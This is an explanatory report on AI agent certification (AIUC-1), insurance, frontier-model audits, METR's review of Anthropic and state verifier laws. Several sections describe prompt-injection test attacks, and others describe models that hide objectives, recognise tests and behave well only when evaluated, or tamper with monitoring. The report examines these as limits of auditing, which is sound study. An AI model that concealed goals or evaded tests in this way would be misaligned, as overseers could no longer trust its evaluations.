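The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants one assessment to satisfy both a vendor's customers and its insurer. The startup launched in July 2025 with a standard called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and insurance for AI agents. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist explained that companies looking to buy an AI agent don't know whether to trust the seller, so AIUC would offer both a certificate and insurance. Kvist likened the certificate to SOC 2, according to Fortune (2025).

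### Six areas and 51 requirements

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements. It appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from other customers |
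| Security | 10 | Have the agent attacked in tests at least every quarter |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Decide who must approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons |

The January version had 49 requirements, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. The software vendor Aguardic counted seven on data and nine on security in a version with 49, so the two added since are probably those on leaked passwords and on insecure code written by agents. The January update changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Two companies certified a year apart may therefore have met noticeably different criteria, and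 a buyer comparing them needs to know which version each one met.

Some requirements apply only to agents with certain capabilities, and others are optional. Aguardic describes all the data and privacy requirements as mandatory and the security requirements as a mix of mandatory and optional. In AIUC's submission, at least five requirements in other areas are optional, including human review of high-risk outputs and a way for users to pause or stop the agent. The AI Act requires human oversight of hiring tools, so a certificate earned without meeting those two requirements could leave the résumé-screening firm with more to prove in Europe.

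Each requirement also has its own list of controls. A company "should" have some of them and "may" add others, which AIUC calls supplemental.

### What counts as evidence

AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay a refund without authority. One requirement, D003, is that the company restrict unsafe use of tools. The evidence would be the settings that limit which tools the agent can use, the caps on how often or how much it can pay, and the log of what it did. Human approval of sensitive payments is supplemental.

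Another requirement, D004, covers outside testing of the same restrictions. The tester tries to get the agent to pay refunds it shouldn't, open restricted data, or make decisions outside its job. The report records the acceptance criteria, what went wrong, and whether the fixes worked on retesting. A SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would be comfortable with the evidence for D003, but neither scheme requires the attacks in D004.

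E004, the requirement on accountability for changes, is closer to ordinary management auditing. The company lists the changes that need formal approval, names an approver for each, and keeps the approvals with the evidence behind them. AIUC's examples of such changes include choosing a new model, removing a safeguard, and any change that moves performance on the company's tests by 10% in either direction. The screening firm would need a signed approval to move from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the approver could still sign for a model that was worse for women.

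The handling of bias, for example, depends heavily on the company's own list of risks. The requirement on preventing harmful outputs mentions bias alongside angry replies and deception. Under it, a company should have a filter for biased statements, while fairness checks are supplemental. The filter would not detect that the screening tool misses 40% of qualified women, because the tool makes no biased statements.

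C012 is a better option for the firm. It covers outside testing for risks the firm defines itself. The firm could define a gap in recall between men and women as a high risk and have someone measure it every quarter. But the firm would have to raise the problem itself, and C012 doesn't set a maximum gap.

### From scoping to certificate

Suppose the firm adds an assistant that emails applicants and books interviews, and wants it certified. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, a company that makes customer-service AI agents, describes four stages that take roughly four to ten weeks.

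The first is scoping, which PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* describes as settling the agent, tools and data flows under review. Schellman, the first audit firm to offer the certification, starts with a client's highest-risk agents. But the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to put forward. The screening firm could certify the interview assistant and leave out the tool that scores applicants. An employer that saw only the badge might assume it covered both.

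In the second stage, the firm gives an outside auditor its policies, settings and records. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British Standards Institution, also audits companies' operational controls for the scheme. The number of auditors is growing. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas separate accreditation bodies check the auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

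The third stage is technical testing. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, says the auditor does this, but AIUC says it runs the tests itself. They can involve more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki, gives a figure of just over 2,000 for the software company UiPath, so the number seems to vary by agent. Mindgard says the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attack. For example, a hidden instruction might arrive in a message, in a web page or in another language.

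Finally, the auditor reports on the controls, and AIUC reviews the material and decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if AIUC retests the agent at least every three months.

These retests are an advantage when the product changes. A New York bias audit lasts a year whatever the vendor changes, but under AIUC-1 a new model would be tested within about three months. In that time, the assistant could still email thousands of applicants. A test of the assistant also wouldn't include the scoring tool unless the firm had put it in scope.

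Mindgard found no published procedure or grace period for failed retests, so an employer whose contract requires the certificate can't tell whether the certificate would end immediately after a failure or only after months of repairs. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy the requirements on safety and society. That is true of the two society requirements, which let a company "implement or document" safeguards, but three of the 12 safety requirements call for outside tests every three months.

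### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes artificial voices and ElevenAgents, a product businesses use to build agents that talk to customers. In February 2026 it became the first company to have an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Bridge Middle East reported that the certification involved over 5,000 simulations across security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the simulations included hallucinations and prompt injection.

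ElevenLabs names one example of an insurable loss, an agent giving a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest (2026), an automated summary of an interview with Kvist, adds data leakage and says clients choose their three to five biggest risks to insure. According to the newsletter Why You Should Join, AIUC's insurance can also cover intellectual property claims, defamatory outputs and mistakes with tools. People outside the deal cannot tell which of these risks ElevenLabs chose to insure.

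Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. This leaves open whether those customers are insured themselves or would have to recover their losses from ElevenLabs, which would matter to a hotel whose agent promised free rooms. ElevenLabs credits "leading insurers" with the cover but doesn't name them, and the public accounts don't include the limit, the price or the exclusions. Bridge Middle East's claim that voice agents can now be insured "just like any human employee" is therefore hard to support, especially since a business buying general liability insurance doesn't usually have to pick the few kinds of mistake its staff might make.

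It is also unclear how much ElevenLabs' customers can learn from the tests. ElevenAgents powers more than three million agents, or about 600 for every simulation. Each business gives its agents its own instructions, information and tools. An agent that can change bookings or issue refunds can do much more harm than one that only reads out opening hours, although both run on the same certified product.

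Although it sells certificates, AIUC made much the same point to the Financial Stability Board. It argued that a supplier's certificate can inform a bank's checks but doesn't show that the bank has configured and controlled its own agent properly. It also asked the Board not to treat certification as a synonym for assurance. By the same reasoning, the hotel should still test its own agent.

### Later certificates and partnerships

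Other companies have also been certified, including UiPath, whose certification AI Era dates to March 2026. In November, BlackLine said it was the first company with an agent platform for financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These reports don't show how many certified companies have also bought insurance, which is a separate product. ElevenLabs remains the best-known policyholder.

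By early December 2026, no claims under these policies, failed retests or withdrawn certificates had become public. This is weak evidence that the agents work well, because the first policy was only ten months old, claims often settle privately, and vendors have an incentive not to disclose failures.

Buyers can now find the certificate more easily. In July the Cloud Security Alliance began letting companies in its registry display an AIUC-1 mark (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The mark is a useful addition because it requires outside testing, while some labels in the registry are based only on suppliers' own answers.

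In October AIUC formed a more important partnership with the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes an offering that combines the two assessments. A vendor could use it to show both that it protects its customers' data and that its agent has been tested against attacks. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" is an overstatement, since neither assessment includes a maximum error rate for a hiring tool. The AICPA's backing does give AIUC-1 some of the professional authority it lacked as a startup's own standard.

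### One assessment for customers and an insurer

Of the schemes so far, AIUC-1 comes closest to a single proof that both customers and an insurer can use. Munich Re normally keeps its assessments confidential, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives an underwriter little to base a price on. With AIUC-1, the customer can read the audit report and the underwriter can use the same test results. According to Why You Should Join, safer agents get better terms, and the makers of riskier ones have to fix them before they can buy insurance.

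The insurance itself may also reassure customers, as Munich Re's cover can, but they would have more reason for confidence if they could see the policy's limit and exclusions.

However, the underwriter that accepts AIUC-1 is the company that wrote it. Stronger evidence of reuse would be an unrelated insurer lowering its price, or skipping part of its own assessment, because of the certificate. ElevenLabs' statement that the results enabled "leading insurers" to offer cover suggests that outside companies give the tests some weight, but nobody has said whether those insurers would have accepted the results if AIUC had not arranged the policy. In another case, Armilla and Munich Re each evaluated MKIII's loan-default model separately.

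The certificate also applies only to the system described in its scope. If an insurer covers the interview assistant with one model and three tools, its risk changes when the firm adds a fourth tool that can reject applicants. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after a change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. It prefers to repeat only the affected tests if the bank can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. Banks could then reuse a lot of evidence after an update, but this condition is hard to meet when the language model is replaced, because a new model can change the agent's behaviour everywhere.

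### What simulated attacks can't measure

An insurer wants to know how much an agent will lose in a year. For refund fraud, a rough estimate would be:

expected loss = conversations × share that are attacks × share of attacks that succeed × average cost

Simulated attacks help with only the third of these. Suppose a shop's agent has a million conversations a year, 50 of 5,000 simulated attacks succeed (1%), and each bad refund costs $400. If one conversation in 1,000 is a real attack, the shop should expect ten successful frauds a year and a loss of $4,000. If fraudsters discover the shop and one conversation in 20 is an attack, it should expect 500 frauds and a loss of $200,000 with the same test results.

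The 1% is also uncertain, because real attackers don't choose their methods at random. Someone who finds one of the 50 attacks that work will use it again and probably tell others. Many scenarios are also versions of one another, so 5,000 of them provide less information than 5,000 unrelated tests would, as with the résumés that shared a template.

Honest customers can cause losses too, by asking about an unusual ticket and getting the wrong answer. AIUC's hallucination tests help, but an insurer would also need to know how often customers ask such questions, which it can learn only from records of real use. ElevenLabs' millions of agents could eventually produce very good data on this, if insurers get to see it.

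The attacks are still useful because they can expose a fault before a criminal does. If two agents faced the same scenarios, the results would also help an insurer judge which was riskier. An insurer could reasonably refuse to cover a bad agent based on the results, but they are a poor basis for pricing cover for a good one.

### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. According to Schellman, AIUC's team also helps clients get set up. Zeltser considers these incentives the most serious question about the scheme and compares them to those of credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rate. Zack Korman, a security researcher, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Mike Kim, who runs an AI governance consultancy, told Mindgard that every buyer should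 understand the arrangement before committing.

AIUC may pass too many agents, because vendors pay for certificates and a vendor that fails may not come back. It may also write requirements that suit its own tests and policies, even where other requirements would protect customers better. The outside auditors are some protection against the first risk, because Schellman, BSI and Sensiba wouldn't want to damage their reputations in other work with one careless report. But the vendor chooses its auditor, AIUC can decide which auditors remain accredited, and the auditors don't run the attacks.

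AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC, which isn't a licensed insurer itself, designs the policies, sets the price and agrees the cover on behalf of a licensed insurer, which pays any claims. If so, the founders' argument is weaker. One reported partner is Beazley, the specialist insurer that already asks clients about AI governance. AIUC earns commission on the premiums and possibly a further payment if claims stay low.

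Suppose AIUC sells $10 million of cover for a 20% commission, plus a $500,000 bonus if claims stay below $5 million. These figures are invented.

| | Claims of $3 million | Claims of $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC receives | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| Insurer's result before other costs | $4.5 million profit | $7 million loss |

AIUC is worse off in the bad year, so the founders are partly right, but it still earns $2 million while the insurer loses $7 million. The larger threat to AIUC is that the insurer will withdraw, leaving it with no policies to sell. That could be a powerful incentive over several years, but it is weaker in the short run because AIUC receives its commission when it sells a policy, and serious claims may take years to appear.

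The reply also doesn't apply to agents that are certified but not insured. If one of those fails, AIUC risks its reputation but no insurance money. AIUC sells certification and insurance separately, so many of its customers could have only the certificate.

The insurer is in a better position to keep AIUC honest, because it has its own money at stake and can demand to see the test results. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance for AI developers would put insurers' capital behind the assessment of risk. In AIUC's arrangement, the insurer puts up the capital, but someone else assesses the risk. Customers would benefit from the insurer's caution only if the insurer checked AIUC's work rather than simply relying on the certificate.

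AIUC could strengthen its argument by paying a fixed share of every claim itself, or by letting an independent laboratory repeat some of its tests. It acknowledged its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board, and warned that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC's own scheme, because if its 5,000 scenarios all miss the same weakness, every agent that passes could have it, and one insurer might be covering many of those agents.

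## Outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models

AIUC can attack a vendor's agent thousands of times and still learn little about how the developer of the underlying language model tested and secured it. The screening firm has the same problem. By sending Claude Fable thousands of résumés, it can find out how the model scores men and women today, but not whether Anthropic ran its safety tests as the system card describes, whether a thief could copy or alter the model's weights, or whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Outsiders can investigate these questions only with the records and access that Anthropic gives them.

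Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. Without an audit of the model, the firm's fairness test is still good evidence about the 2,000 applications it used, but the firm has to trust the developer about almost everything else.

### What the auditors would examine

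In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed outside audits of companies that develop frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best ones. Auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. They would need secure access to information that the developer doesn't publish. The screening firm wouldn't need such an audit itself, because it only builds on someone else's model.

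The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files; information security failures; and harmful effects on users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues read California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as fully covering only information security, partly covering misuse and unintended behaviour, and leaving out effects on users.

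Discrimination in hiring could count as unintended behaviour, but the proposal focuses on severe or widespread harm, so an audit of this kind probably wouldn't measure how a model scores women's résumés. Brundage and colleagues expect other assessments to cover particular uses, so the employer would still need the firm's own test.

They want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor might find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier version that only staff use. The developer might connect a new tool or relax a filter after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still help with it when other software chains many of its actions together. The developer might also protect its public service well but leave the weights on a poorly guarded internal server, where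 someone could steal them and run the model without its safeguards.

The auditors would therefore also look at the company's computing hardware and governance. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews can show whether staff follow the release procedure or sign off on it under deadline pressure.

Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against. The safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed were too vague to serve as those standards. Without clearer ones, an auditor with better access could see exactly what a company had done but could not judge whether it was enough.

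### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's conclusion is hard to use unless readers know how thoroughly the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating this.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, tested from outside with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
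| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs, computing records and training data; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
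| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that the developer followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 auditor also checks that the model being audited is the one customers are using, which the screening firm can't do for itself.

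The levels measure confidence in the conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. A customer who saw "AAL-3" on a website without the findings would learn very little.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI now, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company might count as one of the most advanced if, for example, it had produced a system in the past year that was no more than three months behind the best available. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, partly in hardware that would prove what a company's computers had done.

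Rough estimates put the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. A firm of forty people could not afford this, but the sums are modest for a leading AI company. If thousands of customers relied on one audit, the cost per customer would be small. This is the best economic argument for auditing the model's developer first.

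An audit can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident when it happened, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Customers could then tell whether an earlier audit still applied.

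Practice in December 2025 was far from this. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They usually tested models, not companies, and only once, under confidential contracts. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues considered that review to be among the first AAL-1 audits.

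Of the 48 listed authors, three work for METR, two for AIUC and one for Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers. Others are from organisations that evaluate or certify AI, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and Brundage works at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing. Many of these organisations would gain money or influence if the proposal succeeded. No author is listed as working for a leading AI company, so the estimates of cost and feasibility come mainly from people who would do the audits or promote them. Not every author endorsed every claim, and the paper includes a frank account of auditing's failures in finance, including Enron.

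### The access that rules assume

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares what AI rules require with what outside testers can check. Its inventory has 21 entries, of which 17 are laws, guidelines and other instruments from 13 jurisdictions and four are included for comparison, such as a vetoed California bill.

They used a five-level scale of access. At the lowest level, a tester sees only how the model behaves. The next adds documents, the two after that give partial and then full access to the model's internals, and the highest is "state-embedded" access. For each instrument, they judged which level a tester would need to produce the evidence it accepts. They compared that level with the highest one that METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute could routinely get under voluntary agreements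 in 2024 and 2025.

A green rating means testers already have enough access. Amber means a carefully controlled arrangement could give them enough, and red means the necessary access isn't in use at any scale. Seth and Sankarapu analyse seven of the instruments in detail.

| Instrument | Access its evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
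| California's SB 53 | Behaviour and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify and related framework | Behaviour | Part green, part amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| India's AI governance guidelines | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Behaviour | Amber |
| OECD recommendation of 2019 | Behaviour | Amber |

Seth and Sankarapu's ratings don't follow from their method. Their table lists the same assumed access for California and the EU but rates them differently. It lists only behavioural access for the Council of Europe and OECD texts. Testers already have that access, so both texts should be rated green. A separate chart places California's law at partial access to the model's internals, which would explain its red rating but contradicts the table. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have rated some instruments on the safety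 claims people would like to make rather than on the evidence the rules accept.

This weakens the word "demands" in Seth and Sankarapu's title. They themselves point out that a company can satisfy a law with its own documents even if no one can check its claims. California's vetoed bill would have required outside safety determinations, but SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reporting instead. A developer can publish everything the law requires without proving that its model has no hidden objective, and customers may mistake its compliance for proof of safety.

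Their technical argument is better. A model that hides an objective during every test produces the same test results as a model without one, so clean results can't prove the objective is absent.

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model with a hidden objective has a 1% chance of revealing it in each test, independently of the others. Then 500 tests would expose it more than 99% of the time, and a clean result would be strong evidence against such an objective. But if the model recognises all 500 as tests and behaves well in them, a clean result is almost no evidence. An auditor who sees only the model's answers may be unable to tell whether it recognised the tests.

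Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let auditors examine the model's internal activity as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If 20 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that catches 95% would find 19 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest ones. Such a probe would be very useful to an investigator, but it wouldn't prove that a model never deceives anyone. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods aren't mature enough to rely on alone.

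They also consider behavioural tests sufficient for narrower claims, including limits on bias. The screening firm therefore needs much less cooperation from the developer for claims about fairness than for claims about hidden objectives or stolen weights.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

After these studies appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of Brundage and colleagues. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

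METR had worked for Anthropic on much more restrictive terms. In September, METR (2026) summarised a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the deepest of the three investigations.

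| METR's work | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| Review of misalignment risks | Its internal risk report | Could redact or veto it, but removed nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

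A customer who hears only that METR examined Anthropic can't tell which of these METR did.

The November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help to build their successors could advance faster than outsiders can assess the risks. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

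The team's main conclusion was that, when tasks are well specified, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double their earlier rate, which METR measured over the 19 months to October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous.

Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

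In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight, since an experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait for a training run. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey and found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

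The assessment doesn't fit neatly into the four levels. It lasted long enough for AAL-2 and included interviews and confidential records, but METR never tried the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR was also answering only one question about the company rather than judging its overall safety.

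### What a reader of the published version can rely on

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. If the worry is that AI is advancing too quickly, this is a fair reason to keep some details private, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because the same details are commercially valuable. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

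Readers can rely on the published version for what METR concluded, how uncertain METR was, and where missing evidence mattered. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so Anthropic couldn't make the report look complete by hiding redactions that mattered. METR also says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely.

The headline estimate of two is the easiest conclusion to assess. The published benchmark analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's own range is about 1.3 to 3, so readers can see roughly why METR considers two plausible. They have to take much more on trust about the causes and future of the acceleration, because Anthropic removed details of algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further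 acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Confidential access made a difference because Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue this.

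An earlier comparison shows how much a public version can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Assessors can disagree even about a numerical criterion, such as a factor of two, when nobody has settled how to measure it.

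Conclusions also lose their qualifications as other people repeat them. AP (2026) summarised METR as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The summary is fair, but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how far it applies to open-ended work. An insurer that used it to predict how often an agent would fail would be relying on something METR didn't measure.

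Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone other than the auditor and the company's managers could then check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Under either proposal, the public would still have to trust other people's judgement of the evidence, but not only METR's.

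### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

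The November assessment gives some support to this criticism. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors at AAL-2 and above would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer.

However, METR doesn't behave like an evaluator that Anthropic controls. It criticised the February risk report, questioned the August one and drew attention to the redactions. METR's *Updates* records around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR can afford to work without fees from the companies it assesses.

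Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An accountant dismissed by one client can find others, but only Anthropic can let METR see Anthropic's unpublished data. As long as that access is voluntary, METR has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if METR is well funded and honest.

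## Government-licensed verifiers

Anthropic decides what METR may see, and no public body has checked whether METR is competent to judge it. A government could address both problems by licensing private assessors and giving their verdicts legal force. Most American proposals call such an assessor an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

In the basic model, the state chooses an outcome, such as fewer injuries from a certain kind of AI. A licensed verifier works out what systems must do to achieve that outcome and checks whether they do it. A developer whose system passes gets some legal benefit. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that technical rules in statutes soon go out of date. AI Frontiers traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who calls his version "private governance".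 Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, Ball's proposal would have a private body audit each certified developer once a year and would protect the developer from civil claims over other people's misuse of its models. Most legislators have offered smaller legal benefits.

A licensed verifier would give the résumé-screening firm a specific criterion to meet. If a state wanted hiring tools to serve qualified men and women equally well, the verifier might require recall for women to be within five percentage points of recall for men, and repeat the test whenever the language model changed. The firm's tool has a gap of 20 points and would fail, but the firm and its customers would know why.

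### Connecticut's pilot

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) orders the state's Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot that ends on 31 March 2031. The department may approve up to five verifiers, and developers can choose whether to use them. The department must pay for the pilot "within available appropriations", so it may get no extra money.

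The section takes effect on 1 October 2027. According to BABL AI, a pilot in another Connecticut law, Public Act 26-15, starts earlier, on 1 July 2027. The two are probably versions of the same scheme, since a Connecticut General Assembly summary (2026) shows that the other pilot also allows five verifiers and has the same university institute evaluate it.

An organisation that wants approval as a verifier must list the harms it will check for. For each risk, it proposes a definition of the acceptable level, a way of measuring it, a target, and the data behind the target. This departs from the basic model, in which the state sets the outcome, because verifiers propose the outcome and officials in a consumer department decide whether it is good enough. Two verifiers could win approval with different targets for the same risk.

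Each verifier must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use. The screening firm would probably need a reassessment if it moved from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

Verification gives a company a small legal benefit. The company can use it as evidence only if a private party sues over personal injury or property damage and the state approved the verifier to assess that kind of harm. The court can then weigh it with the other evidence. A company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, seriously misled the verifier, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. If the attorney general or a state agency brings the case, the company can't use the verification.

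This would do very little for the screening firm. A rejected applicant's discrimination claim probably isn't a claim for personal injury or property damage, so the firm couldn't rely on its verification in the kind of lawsuit it has most reason to fear. The verification could still help persuade customers and insurers, since section 47 doesn't limit its use outside court.

The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, and the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy must report to the legislature a month later. By then the section will have been in force for only 15 months, during which the department has to approve verifiers and the verifiers have to assess models. Injury lawsuits often take longer than that, so the evaluators will be able to count how many companies took part but may find no case in which a court considered a verification.

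### Ohio's presumption against liability

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* offers a much bigger reward. The attorney general would license verifiers for particular risks and, if the verifiers wished, particular markets. If someone sued a verified developer or deployer over an injury or property damage, the court would start by presuming that the company wasn't liable. This presumption would apply only if the verification covered the risk that caused the harm and was in force at the time.

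The injured person could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. She would have to prove that the company committed at least one of six listed kinds of misconduct, which include recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding a newly discovered risk and ignoring a required correction. She would also have to prove that the misconduct was a proximate cause of her injury, meaning that it was connected closely enough to the injury for the law to hold the company responsible.

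Suppose an engineering app miscalculates the load on a balcony, and the balcony falls on a neighbour. A licensed verifier had passed the app for this risk. If the developer had hidden a fault from the verifier, the neighbour could win. But if the developer was guilty only of ordinary carelessness and the verifier was lenient, the neighbour would probably lose, because neither is on the list.

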